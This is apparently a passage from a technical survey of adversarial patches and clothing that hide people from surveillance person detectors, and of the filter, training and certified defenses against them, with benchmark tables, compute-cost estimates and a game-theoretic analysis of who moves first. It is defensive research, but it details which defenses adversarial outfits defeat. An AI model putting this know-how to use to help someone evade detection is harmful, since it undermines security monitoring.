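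PAD, also from 2024, needs no training. It searches for regions whose content has little to do with their surroundings and which compress differently from the rest of the image, then outlines them with the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose segmentation network. Comparing regions makes it extremely slow.

Chiang and colleagues' method, adversarial pixel masking, places a network called MaskNet in front of the detector. MaskNet outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the software multiplies the pixel by that number, so a zero blacks it out. MaskNet is trained against the worst attacks a search can find, as in adversarial training, but the detector's weights can stay frozen. On the INRIA photographs, new attacks lowered the combined system's AP only to 82.0, while attacks on the unprotected detector lowered it to 0.5. Adding MaskNet reduced AP on clean photographs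 from 87.4 to 83.0, but this loss disappeared when Chiang and colleagues let the detector's weights change too.

MaskNet and the detector together took 24 milliseconds per INRIA image, compared with 371 for LGS and the detector. Sometimes the mask covered too much, and the detector then missed people near the edge of the picture. MaskNet also failed on small figures and on crowds whose patches overlapped.

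### Limiting signals inside the detector

Convolutional networks, on which many detectors depend, compute a list of numbers called a feature vector for every location in the image. FNC, or feature norm clipping, uses the observation that these vectors tend to be unusually long where there is an adversarial patch. It sets a maximum length c and shortens every vector z that exceeds it:

z′ = z · min(1, c / ‖z‖)

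‖z‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so with c = 2.5 it becomes (1.5, 2). It keeps its direction but has less influence on the later layers. FNC does this throughout the network, so it doesn't need the patch's location or size. The extra arithmetic should add little running time, since it is small compared with the convolutions.

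A pattern that moderately influences many locations, instead of strongly influencing a few, lacks the signal. A related method, APE (adversarial patch-feature energy), first finds regions with outlying features in several layers, then clips only the first layer's features there. UDF (universal defensive frame) adds a frame of computed pixels to the image without trying to find the pattern. Its developers train the frame in alternation with attacking patches.

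### Making the detector report patches

A detector can also treat the patch as another class of object to detect. *Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adds a "patch" class to the last layer of YOLOv2 and calls the result Ad-YOLO. With 20 ordinary classes, this increases the output for each predicted box from 25 numbers to 26, which adds almost nothing to the running time.

The detector needs retraining, but its structure barely changes. Ji and colleagues computed patches against YOLOv2, retrained it on them, and repeated this until they had four versions of the model. They ran five attacks on each version, saved ten patches per attack, and used 160 of the 200 patches to train Ad-YOLO. AP for people on photographs without patches fell from 88.13 to 86.91. Against new patches computed with full access to Ad-YOLO, AP was 80.31, compared with 33.93 for YOLOv2 under attack.

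Unlike a filter, Ad-YOLO does not erase anything, so it can report the person and the patch in the same place. But it depends on having seen similar patterns. In the benchmark, its AP was 8.19 on images with a kind of T-shirt patch missing from its training set. Retraining on a much more varied collection, which also lacked this kind, raised its AP to 37.53. An operator could also set an alarm on the "patch" label, and then the pattern would draw attention to its wearer.

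### Eleven defenses on the same patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, presented at ICCV 2025, tested eleven defenses, two of them with formal guarantees, on patches from 13 attack methods and on eleven detectors. The table gives average AP for people and the running time per image:

| Defense | AP without patches | AP with patches | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
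| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 44 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 62 ms |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 71 ms |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 459 ms |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 832 ms |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 3,419 ms |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | about 30 s |

NutNet is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Its developers trained it to reconstruct only ordinary images, and it masks whatever it reconstructs badly. Two other add-ons, which the table omits, scored below 57 with patches.

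A camera that records 25 frames per second produces one every 40 milliseconds, and none of these filters ran fast enough to check them all. That may not matter much, because a pedestrian stays in view for several seconds, so the software could filter one frame per second. Even at that rate, LGS would take up a whole processor for each camera. PAD is practical only for searching stored footage. Better code would speed up some of the filters, perhaps including Jedi, whose official version is written in Matlab.

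The ranking changed under adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defense. They got past SAC easily but had little effect on PAD. PAD's result may be due as much to the attack as to the defense. The benchmark team could not trace gradients through the Segment Anything Model, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings instead, and a better attack might do more damage.

The benchmark also contradicts the common explanation that natural-looking patches are hard to catch because they contain less fine, high-frequency detail. The team found little difference in fine detail between the dog patches and the garish ones. However, the overall statistics of the dog patches were far from those of the patches used to train the defenses. A vendor can add any published shirt to the filter's training set, but the filter may still miss a new design whose statistics differ from those it was trained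 on.

A filter's accuracy at locating patches was a poor measure of how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet, which was only average at this, left the fewest people hidden. It made little difference overall whether the filter filled the erased area with black, grey or a reconstruction of the background.

The team also printed 30 patches and photographed them at three, six and nine meters. Most defenses that had worked on edited photographs also worked on these, but PAD did worse because it often mistook people for patches. The defenses did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera.

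None of these tests used clothing. The benchmark included patches made with the AdvTexture method, but only as separate patches stuck onto people, and it leaves printed clothes for future work. Its results are still a warning, because the detector missed more people after the defenses had dealt with larger patches, even though those patches were easier to find.

### Patterns that cover the body

In their 2025 paper on adversarial clothes, Zhang and colleagues measured how much size matters, using FNC because it doesn't depend on the size of the patch. They took Faster R-CNN and the INRIA photographs, and set the edge of the patch to

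l = 0.2 · κ · d

where d is the diagonal of the person's box and κ is the size relative to the usual one. A person whose box is 100 by 240 pixels has a diagonal of 260 pixels, so the usual patch (κ = 1) has an edge of 52 pixels and covers 11% of the box. At κ = 1.5 the edge is 78 pixels and the patch covers 25%. Every patch had 300 by 300 adjustable pixels before scaling, so the larger ones gained area but no extra resolution.

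At the usual patch size, FNC kept AP above 53 even against adaptive patches, which are computed on the protected detector, compared with 37.30 for the unprotected detector. As the patches grew, AP stayed above 60 against those computed without knowledge of FNC but fell quickly against the adaptive ones. At κ = 1.5, the protected detector did no better against the adaptive patch than the unprotected detector did against an ordinary one. One likely reason is that FNC limits the strength of the signal at each location but not the number of locations, and a larger patch affects more of them.

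A shirt and trousers cover much more than a quarter of the person's bounding box. Zhang and colleagues optimized a pattern for such an outfit against the undefended Faster R-CNN and rendered it on a 3D person. The detector's AP was 0.03 without a defense, 0.05 with APE, 0.08 with NAPGuard, 0.43 with SAC, 0.87 with LGS, 1.51 with UDF and 5.32 with Jedi, although the pattern had not been optimized against any of these defenses. FNC did slightly better at 7.59, but an adaptive pattern lowered that to 0.91. They then made one real outfit that beat nine defenses at once.

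Results on video are more mixed. In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues ran the filters on videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, whose patterns the evaders had also computed against the unprotected detector. Jedi raised AP from 0.23 to 80.36 on AdvTexture and from 5.94 to 92.85 on AdvCaT. LGS reached 98.83 on AdvCaT but only 0.44 on AdvTexture. SAC reached 60.80 on AdvTexture but did not raise AP on AdvCaT. A filter may therefore work against a particular shirt already on sale, but a vendor would have to test it on that shirt to know.

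Even a filter that finds the pattern perfectly can hide the wearer from the detector by blacking out their clothes. If it blacks out a cardboard square on someone's chest, the head, shoulders, arms and legs remain, and detectors can usually recognize a partly covered person. But blacking out a patterned shirt and trousers may leave little more than a head and two hands around a black shape. The detector then misses the wearer, just as it would if the filter had overlooked the pattern.

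SAC seems to have made this mistake with harmless clothes too. When Zhang and colleagues dressed the rendered person in a random, non-adversarial pattern, the unprotected detector scored 88.52 and the one with SAC only 48.46. They don't show what SAC erased, but the simplest explanation is that it misidentified the busy clothing as a patch and removed the person along with it. If so, a vendor who installs SAC could miss some passers-by in boldly patterned shirts.

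The vendor can reduce the problem by blurring the pattern instead of blacking it out, which preserves the outline of the body, or by also running the detector on the unfiltered image. The newest defense in this group does both.

### Wavelets combined with adversarial training

The 2026 defense, ASD (adversarial spectrum defense), measures contrast at several scales with a wavelet transform. This splits an image into a coarser copy and the details that the copy loses. For a block of four pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the calculation is

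coarse = ½(a + b + c + d)
horizontal = ½(b + d − a − c)
vertical = ½(c + d − a − b)
diagonal = ½(a + d − b − c)

If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a bright stripe of 0.9 next to a dark one of 0.1 has a horizontal detail of −0.8, while two threads of grey cloth at 0.50 and 0.52 have a detail of 0.02. Repeating the calculation on the coarse copy gives the details at twice the scale.

ASD converts the photograph to grey and combines the three details at each place into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. It averages this number over neighboring places and marks the places where the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.17 at the finest level and doubles at each coarser level, because the transform doubles the brightness values each time. ASD then blurs every marked area in the original photograph.

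Coarse levels are needed to remove large shapes from a nearby wearer's clothing, but they may also remove a distant person, whose whole outline can count as detail. Against the cardboard patch, AP was 81.46 with two levels and 58.99 with five. ASD therefore makes three filtered copies of the photograph, with one, two and three levels, runs the detector on these and on the unfiltered original, and merges the boxes. This raised AP to 88.00.

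An evader could respond with a low-contrast pattern, so Zhang and colleagues paired the filter with AdvOD, the detector adversarially trained on faint noise. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no detail at level i can exceed 2ⁱ·ε. They conclude that a pattern too weak for the filter must be faint enough for the trained detector to handle. But the proof shows only that a faint pattern has weak detail, so a pattern with weak detail need not be faint. A large patch of flat color has no detail inside it, yet it can differ from the cloth around it as much as the evader likes.

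They tested the pair with three kinds of adaptive attack. One optimized the pattern through the filter and the detector together, one added a penalty for wavelet detail, and one limited the pattern's contrast to 0.17. The lowest score counts. They attacked the other filters adaptively too, each combined with the same trained Faster R-CNN. In the table, AdvTshirt is a patch on a T-shirt that covers more of the body than the cardboard one:

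| Added to AdvOD | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Jedi | 91.2 | 72.0 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
| LGS | 95.0 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| ASD | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

ASD gained 41 points against AdvTexture but only 15 against AdvCaT, whose broad areas of a few colors have less contrast. PBCAT had scored 60.2 and 56.4 in the same group's earlier tests, so a filter plus older training does about as well as better training alone. Nobody seems to have published a test that combines the filter with the better training.

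The filter depends heavily on the adversarially trained detector. With an ordinary Faster R-CNN, ASD scored 15.86 against AdvTexture and 4.71 against AdvCaT, so a vendor who wanted an add-on in order to avoid adversarial training would get little protection from adaptive clothing.

On the filmed garments, ASD with the trained detector scored 100 on both patterns. However, these garments were not adaptive, and the trained detector alone scored within a point of that.

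The full method took 56.8 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, compared with 22.5 for the detector alone, so a card that could serve ten cameras would serve about four. A version that runs the detector only once took 23.3 milliseconds, but its AP against the cardboard patch was 78.91 instead of 88.00.

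## Certified defenses and what they cost on live video

A *certified defense* comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. The defenses described so far have only been tested on the patterns researchers happened to try. For example, Zhang and colleagues used new clothes to defeat an adversarially trained detector that had scored almost perfectly on older ones. A proof covers patterns nobody has computed yet, even if the evader has the model and knows the defense. However, the proofs for object detectors mostly cover a single patch, and the stronger of the two main methods increases the computing required more than a hundredfold.

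### What the guarantee covers

Take an image x that contains an object with the true box b. The guarantee is that

for every x′ in A(x), some box b′ in D(x′) has |b ∩ b′| / |b| > T

A(x) is the set of images an attacker can make from x by changing the pixels in one region arbitrarily. D(x′) is the list of boxes the defended detector outputs for the changed image. The fraction is the share of the true box that b′ covers, and T sets how large this share must be.

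Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) use T = 0 for the main results in *ObjectSeeker*, so a box that overlaps the person by a single pixel counts. They acknowledge that a box around the entire frame also counts. This standard is good enough for an intrusion alarm but not for counting people in a crowd.

A certificate applies to one object in one image, for a patch of a stated size and shape and a stated set of positions. A patch is "over" the object if any of its pixels fall inside the object's box, "far" if the gap between the patch and the object is more than 10% of the image's height and width, and "close" otherwise. Researchers run the certification on a labeled test collection and report the *certified recall*, the share of all objects that get a certificate.

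Certified recall is a lower bound on recall under attack, so it is not comparable with the AP figures in earlier sections. A detector may still find an uncertified object under every attack that anyone tries. The bound is lower than necessary for printed patterns, because the proof assumes the attacker can set each pixel to any value and ignores the limits of printers and lighting. A certified recall of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a real shirt would hide the other 80% of people.

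### DetectorGuard

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, presented the first certified defense against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network, which marks every place in the image where there seems to be an object. The second network looks at the image through small windows, so a patch can only corrupt the features whose windows overlap it. With a patch p pixels wide, windows r pixels wide and a distance of s pixels between neighboring windows, the number of corrupted features in a row is at most

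⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, a 32-pixel patch corrupts at most 8 features per row if the windows are 33 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart. The network then combines its features in a way that limits how much a few of them can change the result.

The software raises an alarm if the ordinary detector has drawn no box at a marked place. Either the detector finds part of a certified object or the alarm goes off. When the second network misses an object, the software keeps the ordinary detector's box, so accuracy on images without a patch falls by less than one point.

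DetectorGuard could certify only about 30% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, a standard photo dataset with 20 kinds of object, and about 10% of those in COCO. These figures are for a patch that covers 1% of the image and is far from the object, which is the easiest case for the defender.

It also raises false alarms. When Xiang and colleagues ran it with the YOLOR detector, it raised an alarm on 5.2% of VOC images that had no patch. At ten frames per second, that rate would mean one false alarm about every two seconds on each camera. But successive frames from a fixed camera look much alike, so some cameras would probably raise alarms constantly and others hardly ever.

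### ObjectSeeker, step by step

ObjectSeeker masks parts of the image, without using a second network or raising alarms. A patch can't influence the detector if the software has blacked it out completely. The software doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries many masks.

It begins by drawing 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. For each line it makes two copies of the image, blacking out one side of the line in the first and the other side in the second, which gives 120 masked copies. If at least one line doesn't cross the patch, the patch is completely black in at least one copy, whatever its size or shape.

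An ordinary detector then processes all 120 copies and the original image. Most objects have many boxes, some of which fit only the visible half. The software discards a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the original image. It groups the remaining boxes by overlap, merges each group into one box, and adds the merged boxes to those from the original image.

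Merging creates an opening for an attacker who knows the method. The patch is still visible in the original image, so it could make the detector draw a badly placed box there that causes the software to discard the good box from a masked copy. The certificate has to allow for the worst such box. Suppose the good box is b_m. A box that replaces it must cover more than 60% of b_m, and in the worst case this includes all of the part of b_m that lies outside the object. The share of the object that the replacement covers is then still more than

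(0.6·|b_m| − |b_m outside b|) / |b|

Suppose a person's box measures 100 by 240 pixels (24,000 in total), and the good box has 10,000 pixels, 2,000 of them outside the person. The bound is (6,000 − 2,000) / 24,000, or about 17%. Because this is above zero, the good box is safe. If 7,000 of its pixels were outside the person, the bound would be negative and we could not use the box to prove anything.

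To certify an object, the program goes through every permitted patch position. For each one it looks for a masked copy in which the patch is completely black and the detector still finds a safe box. If there is such a copy for every position, the object is certified. The table gives certified recall with YOLOR for a square patch of 1% of the image, without requiring the right label on the box:

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
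|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| Over the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

At the settings used, the detector found only 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects without an attack, so ObjectSeeker's certified recall for far patches was fairly close to the maximum. AP on unattacked VOC images fell from 94.3 to 93.2. If the guarantee must also cover the correct label, certified recall on VOC is about three points lower in each row.

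### One patch and a whole outfit

A shirt is always over the person, so only the last row of the table applies to the wearer. The other rows apply to a bystander whom someone else's shirt might hide. Even the last row is optimistic if the box must fit reasonably well. Averaged over all values of T, certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far patches and 4.35% for patches over the object.

None of these figures is for people alone. KITTI, a collection of street photographs taken from a car, is probably closer to surveillance footage, since its objects are vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. On KITTI, ObjectSeeker certified 82.6% of objects against patches far from the object and 10.3% against patches over it.

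The limit on patch size is less of an obstacle for clothing than it seems. In a Full HD frame (1920 by 1080 pixels), 1% of the image is a square 144 pixels wide. A person 100 pixels wide and 240 high, a common size in street footage, is narrower than this square, and their whole outfit covers less than 1% of the frame. The obstacle, as with filters that black out the pattern, is that little of the person is left.

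ObjectSeeker's horizontal lines would be 35 pixels apart in this frame. To black out a patterned shirt and trousers but leave the head visible, the software needs a line at or just above the collar. The nearest one could be up to 35 pixels above it, and the head is only about 30 pixels high. On average, only the top 13 rows of the head would stay visible, and sometimes none would. The shoes are even smaller, and a vertical line can't help because the outfit is as wide as the body. A detector is unlikely to draw a person box around so little of a head, so this person would almost certainly not get a certificate.

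The vendor is much better off when the wearer has a patterned shirt and plain trousers, because a mask that covers everything above the waist leaves roughly 90 rows of legs visible. People close to the camera are also easier. The head of someone 960 pixels tall has about 120 rows, and at least 85 of them remain visible. The proof could therefore cover some wearers of full outfits near the camera if the detector can recognize a person by the head alone, but not if they also wear a patterned hood.

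The proof also assumes a single patch in the image, so it doesn't cover two people in adversarial shirts. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, with every combination of two masks. Certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches over the object. These figures are too high because the team checked only one in 2,500 pairs of patch positions, as checking them all would have taken too long.

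Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) tested ObjectSeeker in *DisPatch*, their paper on a rival, uncertified defense, using INRIA photographs with a patch on every person. Across the two detectors for which they report results, average AP under attack was 70.4 without a defense and 49.7 with ObjectSeeker. They blame the number of patches per image. That would explain why the masks didn't help, but not why the result got worse, since ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the original image. They may have run it with a stricter confidence threshold. The test is still good evidence that ObjectSeeker helps little when many people in an image are wearing patches, but the 20-point loss probably has more to do with the settings than with the defense.

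### The computing bill for 10,000 cameras

A city with 10,000 cameras, each analyzed at 10 frames per second, has 100,000 frames to process every second. An ordinary detector processes each frame once, but ObjectSeeker processes the original and 120 masked copies, for a total of 12.1 million detector passes per second.

Xiang and colleagues got the running time down to 40 milliseconds per image, or 25 frames per second, by drawing only 10 lines in each direction, shrinking the images to 640 pixels and using eight workstation graphics cards. At that speed the city would need 32,000 cards, compared with about 780 for the ordinary detector if running time is proportional to the number of passes. With the full 30 lines, the city would need about three times as many cards as with 10.

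ObjectSeeker is much more realistic for stored video. An hour of footage from one camera contains 36,000 frames, which the eight cards would process in about 70 minutes with 30 lines. That is acceptable for police looking for a burglar after the fact.

For live video the vendor has to save somewhere, and most savings weaken the guarantee. The table uses DetectorGuard's reported running time of about twice that of an ordinary detector:

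| What the software runs | Detector passes per second | What the proof still covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector only | 0.1 million | Nothing |
| ObjectSeeker with 120 masks on every frame | 12.1 million | Certified objects in every frame |
| ObjectSeeker with 40 masks on every frame | 4.1 million | Fewer objects, in every frame |
| ObjectSeeker with 120 masks on one frame in ten | 1.3 million | Certified objects in the checked frames |
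| DetectorGuard on every frame, ObjectSeeker after an alarm | 0.8 million | Objects that both methods certify |
| ObjectSeeker with 120 masks on the 1% of frames that a patch filter flags | 0.2 million | Nothing, if the evader gets past the filter |

Using fewer lines makes the masks coarser, so a mask that removes the whole patch also removes more of the object. Using smaller images helps up to a point. Shrinking them from 1280 to 640 pixels lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but at 320 pixels recall fell to 41.2%.

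A vendor could also crop out the black part of each copy. The two copies for one line show complementary parts of the image, so cropping would cut the total computation by about half. The proof would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how the detector handles the visible pixels, but the vendor would have to measure certified recall again.

Checking one frame per second, as with the slow filters, seems the most sensible way to reduce computation. For a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds, a certificate in any one of about five checked frames guarantees a detection. The chance of getting at least one certificate is lower than the 63% that five independent frames would give at 18% each, because the frames show the same person in the same clothes, and a person who is hard to certify in one is usually hard to certify in all of them. Someone who crosses a doorway in half a second may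 not appear in any checked frame.

Running ObjectSeeker only on suspicious frames takes the least compute, but the protection then depends on how frames are flagged. If a patch filter flags them, ObjectSeeker never checks an evader who gets past the filter, and the filters in the previous section have no certified guarantee. Using DetectorGuard as the trigger preserves a guarantee, but on VOC it would cover at most the 12.0% of objects that DetectorGuard can certify against a patch over the object.

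Motion would be a better trigger in some places, because the pixels still change when someone walks past in a shirt that fools a neural network. In a warehouse at night, almost no frames would need checking, while on a busy street almost all of them would.

### Faster certified defenses since 2022

Most recent progress has been on image classifiers, which give one label for a whole picture. The main reference point is PatchCleanser, a 2022 method from the same Princeton group as ObjectSeeker. It blacks out small squares in pairs and certifies a picture if the classifier labels it correctly for every pair. A grid of 36 masks gives 666 combinations, including single masks.

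Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, found a way to do most of the computing only once. The early layers process the whole picture through small windows, as in DetectorGuard, so a patch corrupts only some of their features. The software then masks the features instead of the pixels and repeats only the last layers. By choosing the layer at which masking begins, a vendor can trade speed against certified accuracy. These are results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for a patch of 2% of the image on one graphics card:

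| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard (2021) | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

A certified classifier can now run almost as fast as an undefended one, but its ordinary accuracy is 5.4 points lower and its certified accuracy 17 points lower than the slow method's. Unlike ObjectSeeker, PatchCURE needs an estimate of the patch's size and shape.

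A version of PatchCURE that only detects attacks, without recovering the right label, certified 64.7% of pictures at 196.8 images per second. Its accuracy on unattacked pictures was also 64.7%, compared with 79.4% for the same network without the check. Out of every 100 unattacked pictures, it flagged about 15 that the network would have classified correctly.

*CertMask*, a 2025 paper by Lyu, Lin and colleagues, reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for the same patch size, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It masks in one round instead of two, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of masks, not quadratically. But it needs so many more masks that, by the paper's formula, the setting behind the 75.5% requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies of each picture, more than PatchCleanser's 666.

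The rule for choosing a label also seems to have a gap. Wherever the patch is, six masks cover it. If the copies disagree and exactly six agree on a label, the software returns it. An attacker controls what the classifier sees in the other 1,170 copies, and in the worst case could make six of those agree on a wrong label. The paper's theorems are about covering the patch and don't rule this out, so a vendor should check the proof before relying on the 75.5%.

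Training matters as much as the choice of masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs with normally trained classifiers, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits. Training the classifier on signs with the defense's masks over them raised the best model's certified share from 4.8% to 60.0% and lowered its accuracy on unattacked signs by 2.4 points.

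The torso plays a similar role for a person detector. A vendor could train a detector on people whose clothes are blacked out, so that it learns to find them by their heads and shoes. ObjectSeeker might then certify some people in full outfits, though no one seems to have published a test of this. Such a detector would probably also draw false boxes on balloons, lamps and other things shaped like heads.

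A certificate computed in the laboratory also doesn't tell the operator whether to trust a particular live frame. The usual procedure starts from a clean picture with a known answer, but a frame from a street camera may already contain a patch. An operator could check whether every masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked frame. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that this check can never certify a frame in which an attack has succeeded, because the unmasked frame gets the wrong label and the copy with the patch blacked out gets the right one.

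MRCert gets around this by combining up to four masks, which lets it distinguish clean pictures from pictures with one patch. It certified 35.1% of ImageNet pictures that already had an adversarial patch 16 pixels wide, which covers about half a percent of the image. The computation grows quickly with the number of masks combined, since a grid of 36 masks has 7,806 combinations of up to three and 66,711 of up to four.

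HiCert, from the same group's *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), guarantees only a warning. It extends that guarantee to pictures that the classifier mislabels or whose masked copies receive different labels, which earlier methods could not certify.

The fast classifiers could be used to detect people through DetectorGuard, whose second network is an adapted robust classifier. Xiang and colleagues identified the weakness of those classifiers as the main limit on its performance. PatchGuard, the best fast classifier when DetectorGuard appeared, certified 26.0% of ImageNet pictures, and another version of PatchCURE certifies 47.1% at about the same speed. Nobody seems to have rebuilt DetectorGuard with that version. If the rebuilt detector still took about twice as long to run as an ordinary one, the city with 10,000 cameras would need the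 equivalent of 200,000 passes per second. That is affordable, but the operator would still have to put up with the false alarms.

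## What it costs to move first

Clothes made to fool an ordinary detector hardly worked against AdvOD, the adversarially trained one, but clothes made to fool AdvOD usually worked against it. Zhang and colleagues measured both in 2025 with the same test, so the difference comes mostly from what the evader knew when choosing the pattern. Their measurements are enough to work out how much the order of moves matters with real clothes.

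### The game in symbols

The evader picks a garment g and the vendor picks a model m. The attack success rate S(g, m) is the share of frames in which the wearer stays undetected. The evader wants S to be high and the vendor wants it to be low.

Suppose the evader can choose between two shirts and the vendor between two models, with these values of S:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt A | 90% | 20% |
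| Shirt B | 30% | 80% |

If the evader buys a shirt first, the vendor can examine it and install the model that detects it best. Shirt A then evades detection 20% of the time and shirt B 30%, so the evader should buy B. If the vendor installs a model first and the evader can study it, the evader's best choice is shirt A against model 1 (90%) and shirt B against model 2 (80%), so the vendor should install model 2. The evader therefore succeeds 30% of the time by moving first and 80% by moving second.

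With any number of garments and models, the evader who moves first gets

max_g min_m S(g, m)

because the vendor picks the lowest S for the chosen garment, and the evader chooses with that in mind. The evader who moves second gets

min_m max_g S(g, m)

The first quantity can never exceed the second. For any garment g and any model m,

min_m′ S(g, m′) ≤ S(g, m) ≤ max_g′ S(g′, m)

The left side is the garment's worst result against any model, so it can't be better than the garment's result against m, which can't be better than the right side, the best result any garment gets against m. Since the left side doesn't depend on m and the right side doesn't depend on g, the inequality still holds when we choose g to make the left side as large as possible and m to make the right side as small as possible. An evader who moves second can always wear the shirt they would have chosen if they had moved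 first, so seeing the model can't leave them worse off.

The difference is the *price of commitment*:

P = min_m max_g S(g, m) − max_g min_m S(g, m)

In the example it is 50 points.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) states the same inequality for image classifiers and proves that the gap closes if both sides may choose at random among several options, which for an evader would mean switching between garments. The order matters when each side must settle on one fixed option, because *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, for any pair of fixed choices, one side could do better by changing its choice after seeing the other's.

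Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why the defender has such an advantage when the attacker goes first. If the attack doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect samples of it and train on them. They also note that most research on defenses assumes the opposite order, in which the defender commits to a model and the attacker then studies it. The adaptive attacks in earlier sections follow that order too.

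### Four sets of clothes against ten models

Zhang and colleagues started with the detector Faster R-CNN and nine defended versions of it. One was AdvOD. The others added FNC, LGS, IDBD, SAC, APE, UDF, Jedi or NAPGuard, the filters and signal limits described earlier. (IDBD, which is new here, looks for image regions that are both disordered and full of sharp edges, so it combines the signals used by Jedi and LGS.)

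Zhang and colleagues computed four patterns, printed them on fabric and had each made into a shirt and trousers. One pattern targeted the undefended detector, one targeted AdvOD, and one targeted the detector with FNC. The fourth, which they call the *ensemble* pattern, targeted all three at once.

Two actors, between 178 and 188 centimeters tall, turned in circles in front of a camera four meters away. The researchers took evenly spaced frames from the video, so the test covers every viewing angle, and drew the correct boxes by hand. A frame counted as a success for the clothes if the model drew no person box with a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap above 0.5 with the correct box. The table shows the share of such frames in percent:

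| Model | Clothes for undefended | Clothes for AdvOD | Clothes for FNC | Ensemble clothes | Evader's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 99.22 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 | 96.88 |
| Undefended, SAC or NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| APE | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 | 94.53 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 | 82.81 |
| UDF | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 | 81.25 |
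| AdvOD | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 | 76.56 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 | 69.53 |
| **Vendor's best** | **5.47** | **46.88** | **7.81** | **64.84** | |

SAC and NAPGuard share a row with the undefended detector because their figures match its own for all four sets of clothes. Apparently the two filters had no effect on film.

If the wearer moves first, their best choice is the ensemble clothes. The vendor's best reply is AdvOD, which leaves the wearer undetected in 64.84% of frames. If the vendor moves first, its best choice is IDBD, and the wearer, again in the ensemble clothes, goes undetected in 69.53% of frames. Moving first therefore lowers the share of frames in which the wearer goes undetected by 4.69 percentage points.

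Every percentage in the table is a whole multiple of 1/128, so the test probably used 128 frames for each set of clothes. The 4.69-point difference would then be only six frames, and two different actors could easily have changed the result by that much.

With only the three sets that existed before the ensemble clothes, an evader who moves first would choose the clothes made for AdvOD and get 46.88%, while one who moves second would get 56.25%. Adding the ensemble clothes raised the first mover's result by 18 points and halved the gap between moving first and moving second.

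Losing little by moving first isn't always a good sign for the evader. Suppose they own only the clothes made for the undefended detector and the clothes made for FNC. Whoever moves first, the vendor's best choice is then AdvOD and the evader gets 7.81%. The evader loses nothing by moving first because none of their clothes beat AdvOD.

Zhang and colleagues also measured AP on rendered images of the patterns. The evader wants AP to be low, so the roles of max and min are reversed. An evader who moves second can hold AP to 5.97, while one who moves first can hold it only to 17.24, about 11 points higher. Jedi was the best defense against the ensemble pattern in rendered images but ranked only fifth of nine on film. A vendor who relied on the renderings would therefore have installed Jedi and missed the wearer in 87.50% of frames instead of 64.84%.

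### What an average over frames leaves out

The 64.84% is an average, and an evader may care about the worst moment. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) gives the example of a person who alters their appearance to get past airport face recognition. They have one try and failure could be disastrous, so even an 80% chance of success is too low.

Someone walking past a camera has to evade detection many times in a row. Suppose the software checks one frame per second and the evader is in view for five seconds. If the frames were independent, the evader would have about an 11% chance of staying undetected in all five at a per-frame evasion rate of 64.84%, and about a 16% chance at 69.53%. A simple intrusion alarm would therefore probably catch the evader whichever side moves first.

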